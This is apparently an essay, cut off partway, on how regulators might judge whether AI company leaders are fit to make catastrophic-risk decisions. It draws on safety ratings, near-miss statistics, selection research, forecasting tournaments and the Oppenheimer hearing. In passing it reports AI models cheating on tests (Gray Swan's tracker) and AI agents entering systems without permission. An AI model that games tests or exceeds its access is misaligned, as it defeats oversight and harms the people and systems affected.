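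Judging a leader's decision process works well for catastrophic risk, because a lucky outcome would make leaders A, C and D look equally wise. The proposed record should expose D, but it might not distinguish A from C, because it doesn't require leaders to state their estimated chance of disaster or the highest chance they would accept. Adding those two numbers would take little effort and make the record far more useful to a reviewer.

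A good process can still produce a badly wrong estimate. NASA's managers could have written down their estimate, listened to the engineers and replied to every objection. A reviewer would have found no fault with the procedure and would have needed technical advice to see that the estimate was wrong.

People will also write these records with a future investigation in mind. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend. They would look especially at how many decisions changed after a challenge, which is harder to fake than a written claim to have listened. A company could still fake it by proposing plans it already meant to drop.

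Secure timestamps would deal with a simpler trick, in which the company adds objections later to make it look as if it had heard them. Other problems may appear only in use, and the paper does not report a trial at an AI company. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for this sort of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption.

### What do independent ratings measure?

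Until reviewers can see such records, they may be tempted to rely on published ratings of AI companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have reached 54 percent, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

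Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, so a reviewer looking for a leader's limit would rarely find a usable one in these policies. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, and several measured their models' risk against what competitors had already released. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

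Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' written commitments. They warn that practice may differ, and that they scored whether a commitment was present more than how good it was, so a careful leader with a short policy would score badly. Anthropic has since removed its pause pledge, so its score of 34 percent describes an older policy.

Even so, the study corrects one bias. Judging leaders by whether they keep their own promises can favor those who promise little, but the study gives a low score to a company that promises nothing. California's law, by contrast, gives a large developer's lawyers a reason to keep its published framework vague, because the developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating it.

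The Future of Life Institute's index is broader, covering nine companies and 37 indicators, including tests of models, whistleblowing rules and research on controlling future systems. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged their grades. These results for the four companies come from the index's summer 2026 edition, which the institute still listed as current in early December.

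| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | C- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | D+ |

The marks for existential safety, which concern preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities, are the closest to what a suitability review would assess, and all of them are poor. But the experts graded strategies, monitoring and research, so a reviewer can't tell from a D+ whether a chief executive underestimates the danger or understands it and has no good answer.

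The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades leave out OpenAI's July audit, both companies' pauses, Anthropic's disclosures and the decision to withhold GPT-6.1. The institute also relied mainly on public information and could not check what the companies said about themselves. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, which makes small differences between companies hard to interpret.

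Two of the indicators reward companies for agreeing or cooperating with campaigners. One records whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and the other records whether it answered the institute's own survey. A company could lose credit on the first because its leaders disagree with the call, even if they had handled every incident well.

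The two ratings also don't separately confirm that Anthropic has the best safety policy, because they draw on much of the same material. SaferAI, the research organisation where Stelling and colleagues worked, supplied the institute with the indicators and underlying evidence for the safety frameworks grade, though the institute's experts did their own scoring.

Gray Swan's tracker tests the models themselves instead of relying on company policies. Cheating rates range from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A reviewer could use such a result to ask whether a leader knew of the problem before release and what they did about it. The reviewer could not tell this from the rate alone, because a leader may have released a badly behaved model after a serious argument or without ever seeing the test.

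All these ratings apply to a company or a model. A new chief executive at Meta would inherit the company's D+ before making any decisions there.

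## How well can such evidence predict a leader's decisions?

A regulator studies a leader's record to predict what the leader will do with the next model. Some parts of the record predict this much better than others. A long run without a disaster is among the weakest predictors, though it sounds the most reassuring.

### Ten quiet years

Suppose, using invented numbers, a company has a 0.5 percent chance of disaster each year under a careful leader and a 5 percent chance under a careless one. A reviewer who can't tell which kind of leader is in charge at first gives each possibility 50 percent. Ten years then pass without a disaster.

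The careful leader had a 95.1 percent chance of ten quiet years (0.995 to the power of 10), and the careless leader had a 59.9 percent chance (0.95 to the power of 10). The ratio is 1.59, so the reviewer's odds move from even to 1.59 to 1 in favour of "careful", which is a probability of about 61 percent (1.59 ÷ 2.59).

Each quiet year multiplies the odds by 0.995 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.047. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take log(20) ÷ log(1.047) years, or about 65, which is longer than any chief executive will serve.

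The reviewer's starting belief matters more than the decade of evidence. A reviewer who was already 90 percent sure that the leader was careful would end up 93 percent sure. A disaster would be much stronger evidence, because it is ten times as likely in any year under the careless leader as under the careful one. But the regulator wants to act before one happens.

The calculation also overstates the value of real records as evidence, because it assumes that the yearly risk stays the same. AI companies replace their models every few months. If a leader skimped on checks without causing harm when the models were weak, that is very little evidence of what would happen with a dangerous model.

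### Counting near misses

A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses happen more often than disasters, so a reviewer can learn from them sooner. Nuclear regulators already work this way. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, explain that because accidents are so rare, the nuclear industry relies on smaller, more frequent events as signs that a plant is getting worse.

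Suppose, again with invented numbers, that careful companies have 0.5 near misses a year and careless ones have 2. Over three years, a careful company would average 1.5 near misses and a careless one 6. If near misses occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of exactly six is about 0.35 percent at the careful company and 16 percent at the careless one. Six near misses in three years are about 45 times as likely at the careless company, so a reviewer who was 50 percent confident that a company was careless would become 98 percent confident after seeing that record.

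That assumes the reviewer hears about every near miss. If careful companies report all of theirs and careless ones report only one in four, both kinds report an average of 0.5 a year. Both are then equally likely to report any given number, so the reviewer can't use the reports to distinguish them.

If careless companies report only one in eight incidents, six reports in three years would favour the company being careful by about 30 to 1. A reviewer who counted each report against the leader would fail the wrong leader and give every other company a reason to report less.

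Independent detection solves much of this problem, even when it is incomplete. Suppose outsiders detect half of all near misses at every company, whether or not the company reports them. Finding three in three years would then favour "careless" by about 7 to 1. This is weaker evidence than 45 to 1 but still useful, because a careless company can't improve its count by not reporting near misses.

For AI companies, the outsiders could be testers, businesses that rent out computing power, or organisations whose systems an AI agent has entered without permission. Their findings would also help a reviewer estimate how complete a company's own count is. If outsiders find eight incidents and the company had already reported two of them, it is probably reporting about a quarter of its incidents. Some of the shortfall may be innocent, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Anthropic,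 for example, found its own incidents only when it searched old test records.

A reviewer would also have to adjust for the amount of activity. A company running a million agents will have more near misses than one running a thousand, even if it is more careful with each one.

### Interviews and tests

Employers have tried for a century to predict how people will behave at work. Psychologists measure how well a selection method works by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

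*Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the large reviews that pool earlier studies of selection methods. Three of those methods could form part of a suitability review.

| Method | What the candidate does | Average validity |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | Answers the same questions as every other candidate, scored against a fixed guide | 0.42 |
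| Integrity test | Answers questions about honesty, rule-breaking and past conduct | 0.31 |
| Situational judgment test | Chooses between possible responses to a problem at work | 0.26 |

A validity of 0.42 means that roughly 64 percent of the candidates who score in the top half will also perform in the top half, compared with 50 percent by chance. At 0.26, the figure is about 58 percent.

These estimates are lower than the ones psychologists used to quote. An employer can see only how well the people it hired perform. If it hired only high scorers, their scores differ little, and the test seems to predict performance less well than it does. Researchers call this range restriction and adjust their figures upwards to compensate. Sackett and colleagues concluded that the usual adjustments were often much too large. Their revisions lowered the average validity of most methods by 0.10 to 0.20,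 and structured interviews ranked highest.

The revision is still in dispute. Many of the underlying studies tested people who already had the job, and Sackett's group recommends making no adjustment in such studies unless there is good evidence on how far the range was restricted. Critics reply that this corrects too little and understates the value of tests of general mental ability in particular. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) discusses what the lower estimates mean for employers. On either side's estimates, no method's correlation with job performance comes close to 1.

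A regulator should be wary of relying on even these modest figures, because the studies mostly measure success by a supervisor's rating of ordinary work. An executive who ships products on time may earn an excellent rating while running a small risk of catastrophe each year. An interview that predicts such ratings well could even favour that executive over a safer one.

The chief executive of an AI company can also pay for coaching, and would soon learn what a good answer sounds like. The structure of the interview is still worth copying. A reviewer who asks every leader the same questions about past decisions, and checks the answers against documents, can at least compare the leaders fairly.

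### What employees know about their managers

Employees see how managers behave when no regulator is present. Morrow and colleagues used a survey to find out whether employees' opinions of safety at a nuclear plant matched how well the plant ran.

In the summer of 2010, the researchers obtained usable answers from 2,876 people at 63 sites, which was 97 percent of the nuclear power sites in the United States. Employees rated 110 statements on a seven-point scale, and the researchers kept 60 for the analysis. These included statements that safety took priority over production goals and that people routinely received rewards for reporting safety issues. The researchers averaged the answers at each site and compared them with eleven measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

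Sites with better scores generally performed better. The table gives some of the correlations with the overall survey score, which are negative because higher scores went with fewer problems.

| Measure of performance | Same year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Problems inspectors linked to wider habits at the site | −0.39 | −0.20 (not significant) |
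| Safety complaints to the regulator | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Level of extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23 (not significant) | −0.30 |
| Rate of accidents causing injury or death at work | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

The next-year figures matter most to a reviewer because a shutdown in 2011 could not have affected employees' earlier survey answers, whereas an emergency shutdown in spring could have soured their answers that summer. A year after the survey, seven of the eleven measures had a statistically significant correlation with the overall score. But a correlation of −0.27 accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation between sites, and Morrow and colleagues caution that a single survey can't establish that the culture caused the performance.

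The survey also suggests avoiding questions about people's own sense of responsibility. Nearly everyone agreed that raising safety concerns was their responsibility, with an average of 6.5 out of 7, and the answers had little connection with how the plant ran. Employees' opinions of whether their colleagues questioned things and reported problems were much more informative, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.48 with complaints to the regulator in the two years. A reviewer would therefore learn more about a chief executive by asking their staff than by asking them directly.

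The rate of workplace accidents was the only one of the eleven measures with no significant correlation with the overall score in either year, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on near misses. People who wear their hard hats may still run a reactor badly. Similarly, an AI company could have an excellent record of preventing data leaks but be poor at testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Near misses predict a catastrophe only if they share some of its causes, and a reviewer would have to argue that they do for each kind of incident.

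### Who can say no to the chief executive?

Another sign of a leader's intentions is the power of the people whose job is to object, and research on banks offers evidence about it. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013), Ellul and Yerramilli scored US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, on how strong and independent their risk management was. The score depends on factors such as the chief risk officer's seniority and how that officer's pay compares with the chief executive's.

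During the financial crisis, companies that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, better profits and share returns, and less exposure to extreme losses. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with less exposure to extreme losses afterwards. Part of the reason, according to a 2010 draft by Ellul and Yerramilli covering the 74 largest listed companies, is that those with high scores in 2006 held fewer of the private mortgage securities that later collapsed.

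This evidence is more consistent than the studies of directors' financial expertise, whose results conflicted. It is also less likely to reflect a bank's permanent traits. In their working paper version, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself in different years from 2000 to 2008, and also controlled for how closely the chief executive's pay followed performance.

A new chief executive who disliked risk might still have strengthened the risk office and sold the dangerous assets in the same year. The stronger office would then have been a result of caution rather than its cause. This doesn't matter to a reviewer who only wants to make a prediction, because a strong risk office would be a good sign either way.

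Whether risk offices reduce risk themselves or only reflect a leader's existing caution starts to matter once leaders know that reviewers look for such offices. A reckless chief executive could appoint a well-paid chief safety officer and ignore everything that person wrote. The appointment might still do some good if risk offices themselves reduce risk. But if they only reflect caution, they would stop being useful evidence as soon as a regulator rewarded companies for having them.

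### Could forecasting skill stand in for judgment?

A regulator might try to avoid the problem by checking how well leaders forecast ordinary events, such as the results of next month's safety tests. This would work only if people who forecast ordinary events well also forecast catastrophes well.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats, or superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another, and those who did this well earned money. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these median forecasts.

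| Event caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 percent of people die within five years, by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| The same, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain, by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. A later Forecasting Research Institute project found a much wider gap among 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried specialists put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

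Waiting will not settle the argument between the superforecasters and the experts. If no AI catastrophe happens before 2030, that will favour the superforecasters' forecast over the experts' by about 1.003 to 1. Even if humanity survives until 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' extinction forecast by only 1.03 to 1.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion also did little to change either side's views. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by being proved wrong. This explanation fits the participants most worried about AI, who made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. It would also fit an executive who was careful in forecasting next month's test results but careless in forecasts about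 the end of the century.

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found only near-zero correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks, none of them statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate.

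This is the most direct evidence available, and it counts against using a forecasting score as a substitute for safety judgment, but it isn't conclusive. Thirty-eight questions are not many for measuring one person's skill, and many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued. A rule that predicted no change did better than the typical individual forecaster.

The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall, but the superforecasters did worse on AI. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent for the experts.

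Underestimating progress is different from underestimating danger, but experts think the danger is greater if progress is faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a May and June 2026 survey of a newer panel. If AI progresses slowly until 2030, the median expert sees a 2 percent chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period this century. If it progresses rapidly, the figure is 10 percent. So two leaders may disagree about catastrophe mainly because they disagree about speed. A reviewer should ask for a risk estimate under each assumption, and can check the leader's forecasts of speed within a year or two.

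The same survey found less disagreement about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. A leader's view of moderate harm may therefore be a poor predictor of their view of extreme harm.

Some of the gap between the tournament's groups may come from who took part. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. One quoted the report's finding that 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement has a strong interest in AI risk. The AI experts' figures come from only about 30 people.

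Ignorance probably also explains some of the disagreement. A survey of AI researchers, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because reading about the risks made people worried, or because worried people read more about them. Either way, if a leader gives a very low estimate of the risk, a reviewer should find out whether the leader knows the arguments for a higher one.

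The tournament scored forecasts that nobody can check for decades by also asking participants to predict what the others would say and rewarding accuracy. The best at predicting others gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24 percent instead of 3 percent. A regulator shouldn't copy this method, because it rewards people for knowing what everyone else thinks, and a leader who had noticed a danger before everyone else might score badly. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other, and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

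The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in a million, gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities. Still, a reviewer who asked one chief executive for a percentage and another for odds could mistake the effect of the question's format for a difference in their judgment.

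### Screening a hundred leaders

Suppose a regulator nevertheless builds a review that works fairly well. Of 100 leaders, 10 are careless. The reviewers correctly fail 7 of those 10 and wrongly fail 18 of the 90 careful ones. These numbers are also invented.

| | Careless | Careful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the review | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Pass the review | 3 | 72 | 75 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

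The reviewers caught 70 percent of the careless leaders and cleared 80 percent of the careful ones. But only 7 of the 25 leaders who failed the review, or 28 percent, were careless. Most of the failures were mistakes because the group had 90 careful leaders and only 10 careless ones.

The result depends heavily on how common carelessness is. If 30 of the 100 leaders were careless, an equally accurate review would fail 21 careless leaders and 14 careful ones, so 60 percent of the failures would be correct. Nobody knows what proportion of AI company leaders are careless, so a regulator could not tell a leader who failed how likely the reviewers were to be right.

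Even a test this weak could save lives. Suppose a careless leader brings a 5 percent chance of disaster each year and a careful one 0.5 percent. The average chance is then 0.95 percent across all 100 leaders and 0.68 percent among the 75 who pass. Replacing everyone who failed with people who had passed the same review would cut the average risk by more than a quarter.

Eighteen careful people would lose their jobs for every 7 guilty ones. A regulator with that record would spend much of its time in court and might soon lose its powers, though some would accept the wrongful dismissals if the disaster in question could kill millions.

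A second test would reduce the number of mistakes. If the regulator retested the 25 leaders who failed, using a test of the same accuracy, about 5 careless leaders and 4 careful ones would fail again, so more than half of those who failed twice would be careless. Retesting would also let about 2 more careless leaders through. A second test helps only if it goes wrong for different reasons than the first. A charming liar would probably do well in two interviews, but an interview and an independent count of near misses would be less likely to make the same mistake.

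### A dozen people

The hundred leaders are hypothetical. Two recent ratings of frontier AI developers covered nine and twelve companies, so there are perhaps a dozen chief executives to study, which is a serious problem for measuring how accurate a review is.

With twelve people, a correlation between test scores and later conduct must be at least about 0.58 to be statistically significant. None of the three selection methods above averages a correlation that high, even for ordinary jobs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, a researcher would need about 85 leaders. If twelve companies each changed their chief executive every six years, reaching that number would take more than 40 years, and the technology would change greatly in that time.

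Adding the directors would bring in more people but not much more evidence, because eight directors who approve the same release have made one joint decision. Leaders who fail the review would also drop out of the study, like the bankers who withdrew after the FSA's interviews.

The researcher would also need an outcome to predict. There has been no AI catastrophe, so the study would have to use an imperfect substitute, such as near misses or broken commitments.

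A regulator could test its methods on people other than AI leaders. Several hundred managers at AI companies make smaller decisions about safety, and chemical plants and airlines employ many more. If an interview failed to predict how any of them handled warnings, the regulator should drop it. Success would be encouraging, although Morrow and colleagues say nobody knows whether their own results apply outside nuclear power.

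An unvalidated test is too weak to justify removing a leader by itself, but it can help a regulator decide which companies to examine closely. In the screening example, the 25 leaders who failed included 7 of the 10 careless ones. If the regulator only had the staff to examine a quarter of the companies, it would find more than twice as many careless leaders by starting with those 25 as by choosing at random. More mistakes are acceptable at this stage because a careful leader who is wrongly selected faces some delay and annoyance but doesn't lose their career.

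There is at least as much reason to be suspicious of a pass as of a failure. Three of the 75 leaders who passed are careless, and each can now tell the board, investors and safety team that the regulator found nothing wrong.

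## What goes wrong when a review tests opinions?

A regulator could ask the heads of AI companies how likely a catastrophe is and fail anyone whose answer seemed too low. Leaders would soon learn which answer passes. Reviewers might also end up choosing people who agree with them, and a government could use the test to punish its critics.

### What the 2023 signatories did next

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not.

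Signing committed nobody to do anything, but in July 2023 OpenAI promised to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to learn how to control superintelligent systems. The two leaders of that work left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. Altman may have meant what he signed, but a reviewer could not have learned from his signature how he would divide scarce computing power between safety and sales.

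Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, in what it called an experimental release, about three weeks before it published the model's safety document. The lapse was fairly small, but a company whose AI chief compares the danger of AI to that of nuclear war might be expected to publish the safety document first.

The signature may still have been somewhat informative. All three companies whose leaders signed received better grades than Meta in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. But this compares only four companies, and the index gives some credit for public positions.

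A review that rewarded such statements would make them less informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful leaders were twice as likely as careless ones to sign in 2023. A reviewer who thought there was a 50 percent chance that a leader was careful would raise that estimate to 67 percent after seeing the signature. If a licence depended on signing, perhaps 95 percent of careful leaders and 90 percent of careless ones would sign, and a signature would raise the estimate only to 51 percent.

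### Elon Musk and xAI

In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He had incorporated an AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared.

Musk didn't break the literal terms of the letter. xAI unveiled its first model, Grok, in November 2023, more than six months after the letter, and on its own tests the model was weaker than GPT-4. Musk had said in July that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause was unrealistic, so he would rather take part. Chief executive D could give the same defence, but it works only if xAI was more careful than the companies it was racing.

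xAI's record suggests otherwise. In February 2025 it published a draft safety policy and promised a final version within three months, but took six. It released Grok 4 that July without a safety report, which it published about six weeks later. In the week of the release, Grok produced posts praising Hitler after xAI changed its instructions. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and of children, and British and EU regulators opened investigations.

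The posts and images did harm, but they are weak evidence of how Musk estimates the chance of human extinction. The late safety report is more useful to a reviewer because xAI could easily have published it on time. Competition could explain why Musk built Grok 4, but it hardly explains why xAI released the model without a safety report, which its main rivals normally published.

Musk also backed a California bill in August 2024 that would have imposed safety duties on large AI developers, including xAI. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic gave it qualified support. A review that counted these positions as conduct would still be testing opinions, because lobbying is political speech and a careful leader can believe that a safety bill is badly written.

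### When words and conduct matched

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than it had used before, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This was consistent with Amodei's warnings, although the company still sold the model.

A later decision required more sacrifice. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*, a Ukrainian article citing Reuters. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if the safety work was still unsatisfactory in January. He estimated that the leading US companies were only a few months apart, so a six-week delay could affect Anthropic's position.

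If that account is right, the delay is better evidence than most of the pauses earlier in the year, which followed embarrassing incidents. But a reviewer would need to check in January whether Anthropic kept to the delay and what it did with its chips in the meantime. Delaying is also consistent with the company's long record of public warnings, so even a sincere delay is partly good publicity.

### Reviewers who prefer people like themselves

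Even a leader who answered honestly could pass or fail depending on who sat on the panel, because specialists' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ so widely. A reviewer who puts the risk at 10 percent may sincerely see an estimate of 0.1 percent as poor judgment, and may seem alarmist to a colleague who holds the lower estimate.

If the same panel reviewed every company, its mistakes could spread through the whole industry, because the chief executives would all share the panel's opinion of the danger. This kind of review could produce groupthink, whereas bank supervisors look for directors who resist it.

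The people who appoint the reviewers have opinions too. President Trump has called fears about AI a hoax. Reviewers could fail leaders for worrying too much under a president with that view, and for worrying too little under the next one. A sensible executive would then say as little as possible about the risk, which would deprive reviewers of evidence they need.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

The United States once judged J. Robert Oppenheimer partly by his views on a catastrophic technology. He had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. By 1953 he was a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, and needed a security clearance to see its secrets.

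In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower had Oppenheimer's access cut off. On 23 December the AEC's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, sent Oppenheimer a letter with 24 charges.

Twenty-three of them concerned his Communist and left-wing associations, mostly from before and during the war. The most damaging was about his friend Haakon Chevalier, who had told him in the winter of 1942–43 that an acquaintance could pass scientific information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused to help, but waited months before reporting the approach and then gave security officers a false account of it.

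The last charge was about the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 Oppenheimer had chaired a committee of scientific advisers that unanimously opposed a crash programme to build one. He and five colleagues warned that it might become a weapon of genocide. In January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer kept opposing the bomb after that and persuaded other scientists not to work on it.

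A three-member board heard about forty witnesses in April and May 1954, including Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed hardest for the hydrogen bomb. He testified that he believed Oppenheimer was loyal. But if the question was one of "wisdom and judgment", as shown by Oppenheimer's actions since 1945, Teller thought it would be wiser to deny the clearance. This was close to a test of safety judgment, and Teller was applying it to a man who had opposed Teller's project.

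All three board members concluded that Oppenheimer was loyal and had been unusually good at keeping secrets. But Gordon Gray and Thomas Morgan voted to deny him clearance. They found that he had disregarded security rules, was open to influence and had been less than candid in his testimony. They also found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing" to make them doubt whether the government should employ him on defence work again.

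This last finding is hard to defend. Gray and Morgan objected to Oppenheimer's lack of enthusiasm for the bomb, which they believed had slowed the work because other scientists followed his lead. The board did not find that he had urged other scientists not to work on it, or that he had openly opposed it after Truman's decision. Gray and Morgan treated his lack of enthusiasm as conduct, but he could have avoided their criticism only by showing enthusiasm he did not feel.

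Ward Evans, a chemist, dissented. He found no evidence in the testimony that Oppenheimer had hindered the development of the hydrogen bomb. He also pointed out that the AEC had cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, when it already knew most of the facts about his past.

The five commissioners of the AEC voted 4–1 against Oppenheimer on 29 June, one day before his clearance was due to expire. The majority did not adopt the board's reasons. Three of them, including the chairman, Lewis Strauss, relied on what they called fundamental defects in Oppenheimer's character, citing his false statements and his continued association with people such as Chevalier. They wrote that he had been entitled to his opinion on the hydrogen bomb and that they had attached no importance to it. The fourth, Thomas Murray, called him disloyal for failing to obey the security system.

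Henry Smyth, the only physicist among the commissioners, dissented. He found no sign that Oppenheimer had ever given away a secret. He thought the lie about Chevalier was inexcusable, but it was eleven years old. Government agents had watched Oppenheimer closely for years, and Smyth thought the majority had picked a few episodes from his life and presented them as a pattern.

Strauss and Smyth were both commissioners in 1949, when Strauss favoured the crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb and Smyth, like Oppenheimer, opposed it. In 1954, Strauss voted against restoring Oppenheimer's security clearance and Smyth voted for it. Two votes can't show that the earlier disagreement decided the outcome, and Strauss also disliked Oppenheimer personally. But we would expect the same split if reviewers mistook disagreement for bad character.

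In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision. She concluded that the AEC had broken its own rules and treated Oppenheimer unfairly. For example, the FBI had listened to his conversations with his lawyers, and the lawyers could not see some of the documents the AEC's counsel used against him. Granholm did not decide whether he would have kept his clearance after a fair hearing.

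Oppenheimer might have lost his security clearance even if the board had ignored his views on the hydrogen bomb, because he had lied to security officers about an attempt at espionage. But the board judged those views too, so nobody can now tell how much the lie mattered. An AI regulator would also have to take it seriously if a leader lied about a safety incident, but it could discredit a sound finding about honesty by judging the leader's opinions as well.

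The Oppenheimer hearing doesn't show that reviewers should never ask about such views, because it concerned whether he could be trusted with secrets, and his opinion of the hydrogen bomb had little bearing on that. An AI chief executive's view of catastrophic risk is relevant to deciding whether to release a dangerous model. Oppenheimer was also an adviser who wanted to restrain a weapon, whereas most AI leaders run companies that profit from developing AI faster.

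### What may a regulator ask?

In 1971, the US Supreme Court considered a related question in two cases about what states could ask aspiring lawyers. Sara Baird had passed Arizona's bar examination but refused to say whether she had ever belonged to the Communist Party or any group that advocated overthrowing the government by force. In *Baird v. State Bar of Arizona*, the court ruled 5–4 that the state could not reject her for refusing to answer.

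On the same day, in *Law Students Civil Rights Research Council v. Wadmond*, the court upheld New York's screening of applicants' character, also by 5–4. New York asked whether applicants had knowingly joined a group that advocated violent overthrow and, if so, whether they had intended to further its aims. Only Justice Potter Stewart was in both majorities. He objected that Arizona's question was not limited to people who knew what their group advocated, so the state could penalise someone for belief or association alone.

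By analogy, an AI regulator could more safely ask a chief executive what they did when the safety team objected to a release than whether they believe AI could cause human extinction. The comparison is imperfect because assessing extinction risk is part of an AI executive's job, while Baird's politics had little to do with drafting contracts. Licensing bodies can also test professional knowledge. An examiner may fail a pilot who thinks ice on the wings is harmless, because that question is settled, but the probability of an AI catastrophe is not.

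A regulator can also punish opinions without asking about them. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. According to the NRA, she offered one insurer leniency over unrelated violations if it cooperated. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the alleged conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Officials may criticise a group and enforce the law against violations, but they may not use their regulatory power to coerce others into punishing the group's speech. An appeals court later found Vullo immune from paying damages.

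An AI regulator could do something similar without failing anyone in a review, by hinting to a board that the company's other applications would go more smoothly under a less outspoken chief executive.

European human rights law protects private belief absolutely, but allows proportionate limits on expression. In *Vogt v. Germany* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights ruled 10–9 that Germany had violated a schoolteacher's rights by dismissing her for her activity in the Communist Party. Nobody had criticised her work at the school. In two 1986 cases, though, the court had found no violation when people lost civil service posts at an early stage because of their politics. European regulators may therefore have a little more room than American ones to consider a candidate's views, but they would have to show why those views mattered to the job.

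### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The label applied to the company and was not a review of its leaders, but the dispute still shows how hard it is to separate a leader's opinions from conduct that a government dislikes.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The terms for the military always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). At first, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk, and it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025, it asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

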